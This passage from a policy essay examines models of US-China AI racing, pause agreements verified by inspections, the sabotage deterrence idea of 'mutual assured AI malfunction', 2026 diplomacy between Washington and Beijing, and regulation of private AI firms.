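Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his model of racing labs to two countries, one of them six months behind the other. He infers from forecasts by the AI Futures Project that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of discoveries to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. If that research proceeds at a steady speed, the follower catches up in

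ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* compares the follower's progress from copying with its progress from its own research when the leader stops. With *u* at 3.9 and *δ* at 13%, it takes about 12 months. A country with a six-month lead could therefore pause for almost a year before its rival drew level.

In the model, the risk of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the risk falls to 29%, and if both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. But pausing alone uses up the leader's whole lead, so it can't pause for longer without letting its rival overtake it. If both pause, they can continue, and after 24 months the risk falls to 7%.

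These results assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower instead keeps working until it finishes too, the risk is 94% when the leader pauses alone and 79% when both pause for 24 months. A pause by itself achieves little if a less careful country later completes the same dangerous work.

National safety rules can increase the total danger. Gan tested a cap on the risk that the leading country's labs may run each month. If the follower is ignored, the cap lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows development most near the end, when the systems are most capable. This lets the follower catch up, so for a time two countries have extremely dangerous systems instead of one.

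A rule that spreads the delay more evenly works better. In Gan's model, the global risk falls to 41% if the leader's labs devote 5% of their computing power to research on new capabilities and 25% to safety throughout. The model is therefore an argument against some domestic rules, especially those that take effect only when AI is already very dangerous.

### Why agreements have a clock

Gan also examines what happens when both countries agree to stop. He bases this agreement on Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause starting in 2035. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at sites the inspectors monitor.

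Each country would gain from such a pause but might gain more by cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. If one country secretly advances and nobody finds out in time, it gets 3.2 and the country that waited gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

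Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors then have less time to discover a breach, so they must search harder, which costs more. In the example, inspections cost more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months.

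| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 months |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
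| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | It can't start |

A treaty that also limited the number of new chips would presumably last longer. Export controls slow the follower's research, which gives inspectors more time. But if they also mean that the leader would win more from a race, the follower gains less from cooperating. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 55%, the agreement lasts only 10.8 months.

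These dates are illustrative because there is no evidence on how much governments value control over AI or what inspections would cost. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead during the pause is valuable in itself. In his model, a leader that resumed on schedule after 36 months would still finish first, even if the follower had cheated from the start.

The threat to resume development must also be believable. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so inspections don't deter cheating. About six months of joint safety research makes a race safe enough for the threat to be believable. The agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Governments have more reason to sign an agreement when the danger is greater, but they are also less willing to punish a breach by racing.

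### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different punishment. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang. They argue that states should threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. A state might begin by spying on the rival's project and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling systems of the rival's data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves.

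Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the position of the great powers, because data centres are easy to attack. To make the standoff more stable, they suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

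The threat of sabotage could fill a gap in Gan's agreement. A state that considered a race too dangerous to join might still be willing to disable its rival's computers. Firms can't lawfully threaten sabotage.

One serious objection to the plan is that governments can see a missile launch but may not be able to tell when a training run has become a bid for dominance. Nobody knows which capability would make a country dominant, so a government could attack a project that might have been harmless, or strike too late to stop a rival.

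Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued. An AI project could limit the damage by keeping copies of its models in several places and dividing the work among many data centres.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading because sabotage rewards striking early. A saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can wait because it threatens to retaliate after an attack. The victim of sabotage might strike back, and both sides might have nuclear weapons, so sabotage could start the kind of war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

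Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that even an uncertain threat of sabotage may make a government hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rival could cripple. The threat would discourage an open bid for dominance more than a hidden one, so, like a treaty, it depends on good intelligence or inspections.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue with China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it is meant for exchanging views on the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* calls the summit "short on breakthroughs".

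The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. After the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement that covers all major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes further than Joe Biden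 and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power in data centres abroad, and the Chinese government objected. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy. On 20 November, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards but repeated his claim that whoever wins in AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

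By then, the two governments had announced no limits on the development of AI, no inspections and no penalties. An incident channel is easier to agree on than any of these, because each country can benefit from a warning without giving up any of its lead. It could stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But the country where the accident happened would have to admit it, and the Soviet Union's lies about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk show how reluctant a government can be to do that.

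Shared testing methods could matter more in the long run, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until both governments agree on how to measure those capabilities. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Authority without ownership

A government doesn't need to build or own AI systems to use these powers. Chemical companies such as DuPont made CFCs, and governments phased out production by steadily lowering the legal limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit privately owned factories. An AI treaty could likewise require each government to license large data centres and open them to inspection. The government would need to know who has the chips and have the legal power to stop a training run, but the engineers could keep working for private firms.

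State ownership might make verification harder. A government project would probably handle military secrets, so officials would be less willing to admit foreign inspectors to it than to a commercial data centre. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country's security. The Soviet state ran an illegal biological weapons programme and kept it secret for years.

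Government ownership could still help in some cases, because a government may find it easier to stop its own project than to fight a company in court while a dangerous training run continues. Private firms can also lobby against a treaty, move work abroad or help a government hide a forbidden project. A state that relies on regulation therefore needs emergency powers and inspectors who understand the technology.

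Authority over firms also makes a government's promises to its rivals more credible. If the United States agreed to a joint limit with China, it would have to make every American developer obey. The White House Accord would not be enough to do this because it is voluntary.
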